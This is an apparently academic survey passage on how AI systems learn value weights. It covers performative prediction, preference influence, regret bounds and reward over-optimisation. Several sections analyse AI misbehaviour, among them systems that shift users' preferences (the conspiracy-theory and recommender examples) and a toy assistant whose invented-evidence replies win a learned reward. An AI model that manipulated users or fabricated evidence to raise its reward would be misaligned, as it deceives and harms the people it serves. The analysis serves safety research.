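W₁(D(w), D(v)) ≤ ε|w − v|.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single question with two answers, coded 0 and 1, it is the difference between the shares of people who answer 1 in the two distributions. If changing a weight by 1 raises the share of people who prefer the safer reply from 85% to 90%, ε is at least 0.05.

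### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the loss has curvature of at least γ in every direction, which they call strong convexity. They also assume that it is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the weights or in the data. Take two weight vectors w and v, and let d be the distance between G(w) and G(v). The proof looks at the slope of the average loss at G(v), in the direction of G(w):

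1. On the data from D(v), this slope is at least zero, because G(v) is the minimiser there.
2. Replacing those data with data from D(w) moves them by at most ε|w − v| on average, so it lowers the slope by at most εβ|w − v|.
3. On the data from D(w), the minimiser is G(w), where the slope in the same direction is at most zero. The slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance on the way there, so at G(v) it is at most −γd.
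4. Steps 2 and 3 together give γd ≤ εβ|w − v|, or d ≤ (εβ/γ)|w − v|.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining multiplies the distance between any two weight vectors by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. There is therefore exactly one stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most the same factor.

The condition can be strict for comparisons. With full-point questions on one consideration and a weight between 0 and 4, the logistic loss has γ ≈ 0.0177 and β = 1. The theorem therefore applies only if changing the weight by 1 changes the share of people who prefer the safer reply by less than 1.8 percentage points. This limit comes from weights near 4, where answers are most predictable. Near a weight of 1, retraining could tolerate a change of almost 20 points.

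The theorem as stated requires the loss on every data point to curve in every direction. With several weights, the loss on a single comparison is flat in some directions, so it cannot meet this requirement. But the proof uses only the curvature of the average loss, which is positive if the weights are bounded and no direction is flat for every question.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed to converge for large ones. Only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition, so retraining can converge outside the range the theorem covers.

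### A loop with one weight

Suppose a video service learns how much weight its viewers give to excitement. Without the service, their weight would be 0.3. In each round they get used to what the service recommends, and keep a fraction b of the gap between the service's weight w and 0.3. The service then asks them what they want, fits their honest answers exactly, and adds 0.05 because its designers reward videos that keep people watching. If p is the viewers' weight,

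p = 0.3 + b(w − 0.3), and the next w is p + 0.05.

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the service's weight and 0.3 by b, then adds 0.05. If b is below 1, the gap approaches 0.05/(1 − b), so the service's weight settles at 0.3 + 0.05/(1 − b).

| b | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Service settles at | Viewers settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
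| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 2.80 | never | never |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 58.5 | never | never |

Here b is the sensitivity ε, and for a squared-error fit β equals γ, so the theorem's threshold is b = 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that the threshold is tight with an example of the same form. When b = 1.1, viewers shift by more than the service does, and retraining moves the weight away from its stable value of −0.2.

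In both cases that settle, the service's weight ends up only 0.05 from the viewers' weight. An audit that compared the two weights would find almost perfect agreement, although the viewers have moved by 0.05 in one case and by 0.45 in the other. Asking the same viewers more questions would not reveal how far they had moved, since people whose weight had always been 0.75 would give the same answers. The designers would need answers from before the service started, or from similar people who do not use it.

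Without the push of 0.05, the weights in this loop return to 0.3 for any b below 1, so influence alone does not move them. But influence multiplies the effect of a constant bias by 1/(1 − b), which is 2 for b = 0.5 and 10 for b = 0.9. At b = 1 without a push, every weight is stable because viewers adopt whatever weight the service has.

Designers could force the loop to settle, but the resulting weights may not be good ones. If they cap the weight at 1, the loop with b = 1.1 reaches the cap in ten rounds and stays there. They could instead penalise large weights, which increases γ. With a penalty that halves the fitted weight in each round, the same loop settles with the service's weight at about 0.08 and the viewers' at 0.06, both far below the viewers' original weight of 0.3. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026)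 that extra regularisation of this kind can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

The loop also assumes that viewers are always drawn back towards 0.3. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that the same weights always produce the same distribution of data. But changes in viewers' habits may last. Suppose that in each round viewers move a fraction b of the way from their current weight to the service's weight and keep the change. The service is always 0.05 ahead of them, so their weight rises by 0.05b each time and never settles, however small b is. With b = 0.5, it reaches 0.8 after 20 rounds.

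### Stable points and optimal points

A stable point fits the data that people produce in response to it, but other weights might lead people to produce data that are easier to fit. Perdomo and colleagues call weights performatively optimal if they minimise the performative risk, which is the average loss of w on data from D(w). They prove that every stable point lies within

2L_z ε/γ

of every optimal point, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. The weaker the influence, the closer the two must be.

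In one example, the system predicts flips of two kinds of coin, whose biases depend partly on its predictions. It predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ for the first kind and 0.5 − θ for the second, and the true probabilities are 0.5 + (μ + εθ) and 0.5 − (μ + εθ). With μ = 0.2, the best θ would be 0.2 if predictions had no influence (ε = 0). With ε = 0.2, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33.

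At the stable value, the system correctly predicts a 75% chance of heads for the first kind of coin. At the optimal value, it predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the stronger prediction makes the flips less random. So a system that learned value weights by minimising performative risk could lower that risk by making people more predictable. In this example, the optimal value is also further from the uninfluenced value than the stable value is.

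The bound can also be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β in which retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk instead of the lowest.

### What later work relaxed

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may not converge if any one of their assumptions fails. Suppose people give the answer 1 when the system's weight is at most 0.5 and the answer 0 when it is higher. Then no weight is stable, and a system that starts at 0 and fits the latest answers alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

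A better algorithm does not solve the problem in general. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point to a matching precision can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is probably no efficient method. This holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift in proportion to the weights. The hardness result describes the worst case and requires many weights, since the stable point of the one-weight loop can be calculated by hand.

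Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by letting the system choose at random among several weight vectors. Such a mixture is stable if no single weight vector would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random from all the weights a no-regret algorithm has used so far gives a nearly stable mixture.

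The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees the current weights before choosing each answer. People who react to the weights can't do more harm than such an opponent. That leaves only the chance variation in the answers, which averages out to zero.

In the example without a stable weight, if the system fits all past answers instead of the latest ones, its weight goes from 0 to 1, then to 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. For projected gradient descent on a convex loss, the expected shortfall from stability after T rounds is at most 1.5·G·D/√T, where G bounds the size of the gradient and D is the width of the allowed set. With full-point comparisons and a weight between 0 and 4, this bound is about 0.06 after 10,000 rounds. The newer result guarantees only that the mixture fits its own data, whereas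 the original theorem guarantees that one weight vector settles. Neither result bounds how far people's values move.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result to people who react to the whole history of the system's weights, as people with lasting habits would, and to several systems that influence the same people. For several systems, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks local instead of global stability, which lets it drop earlier conditions on sensitivity and convexity. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks because very different parameters can produce the same predictions.

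### Which preferences should count

If a system changes what people want, its designers have to decide which of those people's preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which a person's preferences are part of the situation that the system's actions can change.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand he rates being shown them at −100, and afterwards at +100. By his original preferences the assistant should never show them, and by his new preferences it always should. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases and find an objection to each:

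| Standard | Which preferences judge the system | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Rules out helping people to improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
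| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct, such as what the person would want on reflection | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
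| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have; all must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

Even in the one-weight loop, the error in the service's weight depends on whether it is measured against the viewers' initial or final preferences. With b = 0.9, its final weight is 0.5 too high by their initial preferences but only 0.05 too high by their final ones.

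Many existing systems resemble one of the first three standards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time standard. Under it, the assistant should convert Bob whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps, because his later approval outweighs his first objection. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person whose preferences can change only once and irreversibly. If the best long-run average reward is higher with the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They compare RLHF to the final standard, because evaluators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

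The initial standard does not remove the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy. Retraining may not help. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and he will ask for more of the same each time it learns his preferences again.

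Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would not settle whether influencing them is desirable. Carroll and colleagues assume such knowledge throughout, and they point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, someone might dread exercise but love it after a few weeks of encouragement. The mathematical description of this person would be the same as Bob's. Their deliberately simple examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would.

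Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and propose to regulate influence instead of avoiding it. They borrow the approach of control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system within set limits. Their system would maximise its estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints:

- The person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict too much.
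- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back from its end.
- The person's preferences should stay close to those they would have developed under a baseline policy.
- The system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The second constraint has the same weakness as the final standard, because the system can influence the person who does the endorsing. The third constraint is meant to limit this influence. It adds up the distance between the person's expected preferences and the baseline over all rounds, and requires the total to stay within a budget B. Any lasting change, however small, adds to the total in every round. If the baseline in the one-weight loop is 0.3 and B is 5, the viewers' total exceeds the budget in round 20 with b = 0.9, and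 in round 102 even with b = 0.5.

Kanwal and Tran add a second limit meant to control the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline in each round, not how fast that distance grows. A limit of 0.1 would permit the loop with b = 0.5, whose viewers settle 0.05 from the baseline, and rule out the loop with b = 0.9, whose viewers settle 0.45 away.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the budget and the baseline for others to choose. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, the influence of a human tutor. They concede that a baseline without intervention works poorly when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because the budget would restrict changes that might help.

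## Accurate weights and good decisions

A system's weights affect people only through the options it chooses. A system can learn nearly all the evaluator's weights accurately and still choose badly, or it can choose well every time with very inaccurate weights. Regret here means the value lost, as measured by the evaluator's weights, when the system doesn't choose the best option.

### From weight error to regret

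Let a* be the best option by the evaluator's weights w*, and â the option that scores highest with the learned weights ŵ. Because the system preferred â, ŵ·(φ(a*) − φ(â)) is at most zero. Subtracting it from the regret can therefore only make the result larger:

w*·(φ(a*) − φ(â)) ≤ (w* − ŵ)·(φ(a*) − φ(â)) ≤ |w* − ŵ|·|φ(a*) − φ(â)|.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which w·v is at most the length of w times the length of v. So the regret is at most the error in the weights times the distance between the scores of the best option and the chosen one.

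In the example with twenty comparisons, the fitted weights were 0.89 from (3, 1), and the system chose climbing reply B instead of A. The two replies' scores are 0.67 apart, so the bound on regret is 0.60. The actual regret was 0.3.

The bound is useless if it exceeds the most the system could lose. Choosing the worst climbing reply loses 1.0 by the evaluator's weights, and no two replies are more than 1.0 apart, so the bound is uninformative when the weight error exceeds 1.0. The bound can also be large when there is no regret. For example, weights (6, 2) are 3.16 from (3, 1) but always lead to the same choices. Rescaling ŵ before measuring the error fixes this.

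Null directions are a more serious problem. In the earlier example where harm avoided and autonomy always rise together, a system that happens to settle on the weights (1, 3) shows the climber reply C and loses 1.0, no matter how many answers it has collected.

### When more comparisons do not help

The same failure can occur without a null direction among the considerations that matter. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which acting on the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size above one. Leaving out a third feature on which every option scores zero, the evaluator's weights are (−1, 0.1):

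| Option | Scores | Total by the evaluator's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between options 1 and 2, which differ only on the second feature. The remaining comparison, between options 2 and 3, is the only source of information about the first weight. The evaluator usually prefers option 3, but chooses option 2 with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27.

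After that answer, the fit gives the first weight the largest value allowed by the limit on the weight vector's length, about 1.36 in large samples. The system then picks option 1 and loses 1.0 compared with option 4, so the average loss approaches 0.27 as n grows. The printed proof covers only samples larger than 500, but calculating the fit for smaller samples gives an average loss of at least 0.23, so the theorem holds for them too.

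This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which measures error on the comparisons in the data. An error of 2.36 in the first weight affects one of the 10,000 predictions, so it adds only about 0.024 to the root-mean-square error. The system predicts the evaluator's answers very well but still chooses nearly the worst option.

### Coverage and pessimism

The comparisons cover an option well if they leave little doubt about how its total compares with that of some reference option. Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic rule that takes coverage into account:

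1. Fit the weights ŵ as usual.
2. Collect all the weights within a distance f of ŵ, as measured by the covariance matrix Σ. The estimation bound supplies an f large enough for this set to contain w* with high probability.
3. Give each option the lowest total that any weights in the set assign to it, relative to a reference list of scores v.
4. Choose the option for which this lowest total is highest.

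With x = φ(a) − v, the pessimistic score is

ŵ·x − f·√(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x).

The second term is a penalty for doubt. In the four-option problem, take option 3 as the reference, n = 10,000 and a negligible λ. Zhu and colleagues leave the constant in f open, so suppose that f = 5/√n = 0.05. If the single answer went the wrong way, the scores are:

| Option | Fitted total | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
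| 1 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rule picks option 4, which is the best. With 1,000 comparisons, the penalty on option 4 would be 0.16, and the rule would pick option 3 instead and lose 0.1.

The proof assumes that w* is in the set. The chosen option is then worth at least its pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the best option's pessimistic score. That score is below the best option's true value by at most twice its penalty, so the regret is at most twice that penalty, however poorly the data cover the other options. Here the penalty shrinks like 1/√n, and so does the bound on the regret.

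The same argument works with any other option in place of the best one, so the rule does nearly as well as any option that the data cover well. But it may reject an excellent option that people have rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, over all problems with a given limit on the coverage term, no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than √(d/n).

The choice of reference matters more than their discussion suggests. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the list of scores that appears most often in the data. In their example this is option 2, which appears in every comparison. Relative to option 2, option 1 has a pessimistic score of 0.05, while options 3 and 4 each have a penalty of about 5. The rule then picks option 1, and the loss is 1.0 whichever way the single answer went, compared with an average of 0.27 without pessimism. This is consistent with the theorem,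 because the data contain little information about how option 4 compares with option 2. Pessimism favours options that the data show to be better than the reference, so it protects the evaluator only if the reference is a reasonable default.

### Good choices with wrong weights

A system can also make good choices without learning the weights. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies a system that shows a user its best guess and receives a better version, though not necessarily the best possible. A search engine, for example, can treat the results a user clicked as the ones that should have come first. In data from 16 students' Google searches, human assessors judged that moving the clicked results to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%.

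Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero. In round t it shows the option with the highest total under w_t, receives a correction, and adds the difference in scores:

w_(t+1) = w_t + x_t, where x_t = φ(corrected option) − φ(shown option).

The proof that its average regret goes to zero compares two quantities. One is the length of the weight vector. If no list of scores is longer than R, then

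|w_(t+1)|² = |w_t|² + 2w_t·x_t + |x_t|² ≤ |w_t|² + 4R².

The middle term is never positive, because the shown option had the highest total under w_t. Therefore, after T rounds the length is at most 2R√T.

The other quantity is the product w*·w_(T+1). Since the final weights are the sum of all the x_t, this product is the sum of w*·x_t, or the total improvement that the corrections made by the evaluator's weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most |w*| times the length of w_(T+1), so

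total improvement ≤ 2R|w*|√T.

The last step needs an assumption about the user. Feedback is α-informative if each correction recovers at least a fraction α of the value that the shown option lost, minus a slack ξ_t for poor corrections. Dividing by αT then gives

average regret ≤ 2R|w*|/(α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T)/(αT).

With α = 0.5, the first term for the climbing replies is about 0.13 after 10,000 rounds. If the slack averages 0.05, the second term stays at 0.1 no matter how long the system runs.

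This proof does not require the weights to approach w*. Suppose the system starts by showing the climber reply C, and the evaluator with weights (3, 1) replaces it with A. The system's weights become (0.6, −0.8), which give A a total of 0.38, B −0.28 and C −0.62. If the same three replies come up every time, the system shows A forever and has no further regret. But its weights stay at a distance of 3.0 from the evaluator's, and its weight on autonomy has the wrong sign.

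A new reply that scored 0.9 on both considerations would expose the error. The system would still show A, which is worse by 0.7, and the evaluator's correction would change the weights to (0.6, −0.1). The guarantee allows such errors but limits the total regret from them. Low past regret therefore does not make it safe to stop the corrections and use the weights on different options.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. But their proof introduces a new consideration in every round, and the earlier answers give no information about it. Much better guarantees are possible when the list of considerations is fixed.

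### Learning from an expert's choices

In online inverse optimisation, the system recommends an option and then sees which one an expert chose from the same set. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the system to a resident who learns from a senior doctor's treatment decisions without hearing the reasons for them.

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider (2017), in *Emulating the Expert*, showed how to do this with standard online learning methods. As *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains, the idea is to treat

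w·(φ(recommended option) − φ(expert's option))

as the cost of using weights w in that round. The cost of the system's own weights is never negative, because its recommendation has the highest total under them. The cost of the expert's weights is never positive, because the expert chose the best option. An online learning method keeps its total cost within about √T of the total for any fixed weights, including the expert's. The gap between these two totals is at least as large as the regret, so the regret is also at most of order √T.

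Later researchers reduced the √T in the regret bound to log T and then removed the dependence on T. These results bound the total regret over all rounds when the vector of weights and each option's vector of scores have length at most 1. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose total regret is at most of order d, the number of considerations. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduces this to order √d, but with a constant of about two million and no proof that the algorithm runs in a reasonable time. Gupta and colleagues then proved a bound of 12.75√d for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and T.

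For two considerations, the bound of 12.75√d on total regret is about 18, however many rounds there are, so the average regret over 10,000 rounds is below 0.002. No system can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than √d. Suppose each of the first d rounds offers a choice between more and less of a different consideration, and each of the expert's weights is independently equally likely to be 1/√d or −1/√d. The system can then only guess. Each wrong guess adds 2/√d to the regret, and half the guesses are wrong on average, so the expected total after d rounds is √d.

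Even this result does not show that the weights converge. The theorem of Gupta and colleagues limits the distance between the learned weights and the expert's to about 1.46 times the largest length the expert's weights could have. The algorithm starts with weights of zero, which are already closer than that. The result also allows the system to keep making mistakes forever, as long as the total loss from them is finite. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) presents a method guaranteed to make finitely many mistakes, but for options described by whole numbers.

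Gupta and colleagues' proof requires only that each of the expert's choices be at least as good as the recommendation, by the expert's own weights, even if it isn't the best option. The proof therefore also applies to coactive learning. If every correction recovers at least a fraction α of the lost value, with no slack, the total regret is at most 12.75√d/α.

When people sometimes choose something worse than the recommendation, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) bounds the loss relative to their actual choices by order √d + d^(1/4)·√D, where D is the total value they lost through their own mistakes. If they lose 0.01 per round, D is 100 after 10,000 rounds and its square root is only 10. The system's average performance therefore approaches theirs, but the theorem does not guarantee that the system will correct their mistakes, because the bound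 relative to the best options still includes the 0.01 per round.

### Considerations missing from the list

All these results assume that the list of considerations is complete. Leaving out a consideration is equivalent to learning a weight of zero for it. If the other weights are exactly right, then by the first inequality in this section, the regret is at most the missing weight times the difference in the missing score between the best option and the chosen one. For example, if the missing consideration has a weight of 2 and scores between 0 and 1, the regret is at most 2 per choice. If the missing score has no lower limit, the regret can be arbitrarily large.

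In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a system that keeps improving the considerations on its list, which compete for limited resources with the ones left out. They prove that if the system converges, every omitted consideration ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something on the list.

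Their example is a recommender system with four aims: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, none can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and the system is told to maximise only revenue and engagement. As it raises these two equally, total value first rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

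The loss can be far worse under two conditions:

- For any level of value, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted consideration can fall low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimising any incomplete list then pushes total value below any chosen level, if the minimum of the omitted consideration is low enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each further increase in a consideration adds less value for the resources it uses. Suppose two considerations, s and t, share a budget, with s + t at most 0, and total value is −e^(−s) − e^(−t). The balanced state (0, 0) has a value of −2. A system that maximises only s will pass through (5, −5), where the value is about −148, and continue until t reaches its minimum.

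A weighted sum does not always meet the first condition. If total value is 3s + t and the budget limits s + t, moving one point from t to s always raises total value by 2, so leaving t off the list does no harm. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on which trade-offs are available as well as on what is listed.

A missing consideration can also distort the learned weights on the considerations that are listed, just as a bias towards agreement inflated the weight on autonomy in an earlier example. Suppose the evaluator gives autonomy a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2, but accuracy is not on the list. If the replies in every comparison differ by the same amount on accuracy as on autonomy, the fitted weight on autonomy becomes 3. Suppose the system then chooses between two replies that are equal on harm avoided. The first scores 0.8 on both autonomy and accuracy, and the second scores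 1.0 on autonomy but 0.1 on accuracy. The second reply scores 0.6 higher with the learned weight, although the first is better by 1.2 with the evaluator's weights.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine several remedies, including forbidding the system to change anything that is not on its list. Any gain by its own measure is then a real gain, if the measure values the listed considerations correctly given the current state of the unlisted ones. But there may be little left to gain. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement already use all the resources that diversity and well-being leave free, so total value would stay at 16. The designers would also have to protect things they had not thought of.

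An off switch alone is not enough, because in the worst case the system does damage as soon as it starts. People can get a better guarantee if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often they can intervene. They then give it the considerations that currently matter most for the resources they use, and update the list as the situation changes. In the recommender example, the list starts with revenue and engagement, and people should stop the system when all four aims reach 5.

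The two approaches also work together. If people repeatedly list only the considerations that matter most and least relative to the resources they require, and the system leaves everything else unchanged, the process converges to the best possible state. The proof assumes that total value is concave and the resource constraint convex, which rules out separate local optima. All the interactive remedies also require people to know how much each consideration currently matters, including those not on the list. They help when the full list is too long to give to the system, but not when nobody has noticed that a consideration is missing.

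### Over-optimising a learned reward

Optimising too hard is still a danger even with a complete list. Zhu and colleagues connect their four-option example to an effect that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains on a learned reward.

A small example reproduces this pattern. An assistant gives three kinds of reply. Ordinary ones make up 89.9% of its output and have a reward of 0, and good ones make up 10% and have a reward of 1. The remaining 0.1% cite invented evidence so convincingly that the learned reward is 2, although the true reward is 0. As before, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward:

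| Strength of training β | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Share with invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 97% |

On the assistant's original output, the learned reward is very accurate, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.063. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how much this accuracy is worth after training. If π₀ is the original policy and π the trained one, the gap between the average learned reward and the average true reward is at most

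(root-mean-square error under π₀) × √(average of (π/π₀)² under π₀).

The second factor measures how far training has moved the policy away from the replies on which the reward was accurate. It is 1 before training, 4.3 at β = 3 and 30.6 at β = 8. At β = 8 the bound is 1.93, which equals the actual gap. Coverage is again the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 original replies would contain on average only one with invented evidence.

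Keeping the trained policy close to the original limits the second factor. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for the penalty that language model developers use to do this. The penalty also limits the benefits of training, and developers cannot use the learned reward to decide how large to make the penalty, because the learned reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. They can find the turning point by asking people to judge the trained policy's current replies, if those people can recognise invented evidence. At β = 6, four in five replies would contain invented evidence, so even a small sample would reveal an error that the original comparisons almost never covered.

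## Whether the learned weights are the right ones

Low regret by the evaluator's weights means good decisions only if those weights are good. To get from "the learning procedure converges" to "the learned weights are right", one has to assume six things:

1. The list of considerations is complete.
2. A weighted sum is the right way to combine them.
3. The feedback model is true of the evaluators.
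4. The feedback makes the weights identifiable.
5. With enough answers and enough steps, the algorithm reaches its target.
6. The evaluators' weights are the right weights.

If all six premises hold, the learned weights are right. If one fails, the system is no longer guaranteed to do well, though it may by luck, as the weights fitted to only twenty answers did in the first climbing example. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 53% sure that all six hold. A flawless convergence proof raises that to 59%.

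### What could support each premise

Mathematicians can prove that an algorithm reaches its target, and identifiability is also a mathematical question once the feedback model is fixed. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the weights are identifiable if the covariance matrix has no null direction.

Experiments can test whether the feedback model is true of real people, but they can refute a model more easily than confirm it. For example, randomly flipped answers can look like smaller weights unless the questions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, so some assumption about people always remains.

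The list of considerations can be incomplete in two ways. It may omit something the evaluators respond to. Designers can test for this by showing them pairs of replies with equal scores on every listed consideration. If one reply wins 70% of the time, something is missing or the scores are wrong. The list may also omit something that *ought* to count. If the evaluators never think of the rescue team that might have to fetch the climber, collecting more comparisons won't put the team's safety on the list, so somebody has to argue for including it.

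The weighted sum raises the same two questions. With weights (3, 1), a gain of 0.1 in harm avoided is worth 0.3 of autonomy, whether the reply is already very safe or very dangerous. An experiment could show that people trade the two at a different rate as the danger grows, and then no fixed weights would describe their preferences. Decision theorists have proved that preferences must have an additive form if they meet certain conditions, the main one being that trade-offs between some considerations do not depend on the levels of the others. Whether moral trade-offs should meet those conditions is a moral question. Someone who thinks autonomy matters only when a person is well informed would say they should not.

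Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, rejects the approach more thoroughly. She argues that putting numbers on outcomes fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right, although no ethical theory is widely accepted. Her example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It learns to treat a person in the water as a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge as a reason to avoid pushing them off. When the robot cannot satisfy both obligations, it follows a learned order of priority. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, corrects the robot when it overlooks a reason or ranks two reasons wrongly.

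This design uses no weights, but it still depends on the evaluators being right. Dargasz suggests that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it has learned to put rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would conclude that the judge had taught it the wrong priority.

The claim that the evaluators' weights are right needs a moral argument. An experiment can show that evaluators contradict themselves or change their minds when they learn more, and a theorem can derive conclusions from an assumption about their reliability, but neither is enough to establish the claim.

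### Convergence, agreement and an "objective ethic"

*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) lists five "desired" theorems for an ethical decision-making system and sketches how one might prove them. One is convergence, which requires the probability that the system makes the same decision to approach 1 as the same circumstances recur. Another is alignment with human judgement, which requires the correlation between the system's decisions and people's decisions to exceed a chosen threshold.

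Upreti and colleagues are right to separate convergence from the question of whether the learned weights are the right ones. An assistant that always shows the climber reply C has converged from the start, whether or not reply C is a good one. They nevertheless write that convergence eventually leads to "ethically sound" behaviour, which is true only if the decision the system settles on is sound.

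Their alignment theorem is more like a test that a given system passes or fails on the data. The test is weak because correlation ignores constant differences. If people rate the acceptability of four actions at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the system rates each 0.3 higher, the correlation is perfect. But if the threshold for allowing an action is 0.6, people would allow one action and the system would allow three.

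Two of the other desired theorems can conflict. The system is supposed to choose the decision with the highest expected utility, and small changes in the probabilities of the circumstances are supposed to change its decisions only slightly. But if swerving is worth 1 on a dry road and 0 on a wet one, while braking is always worth 0.5, the best choice switches abruptly when the chance of a dry road passes 50%.

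Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, draw a much bolder conclusion from convergence. They model a person as a reinforcement learner, someone who tries actions and learns from rewards, and they treat the learner's policy as an ethical guideline. One of their theorems concerns Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s:

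Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the true values if there are finitely many situations and actions, the rewards are bounded and the learning rates meet the Robbins–Monro conditions for every action in every situation. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho infer that an objective ethic exists and that people can learn it from experience.

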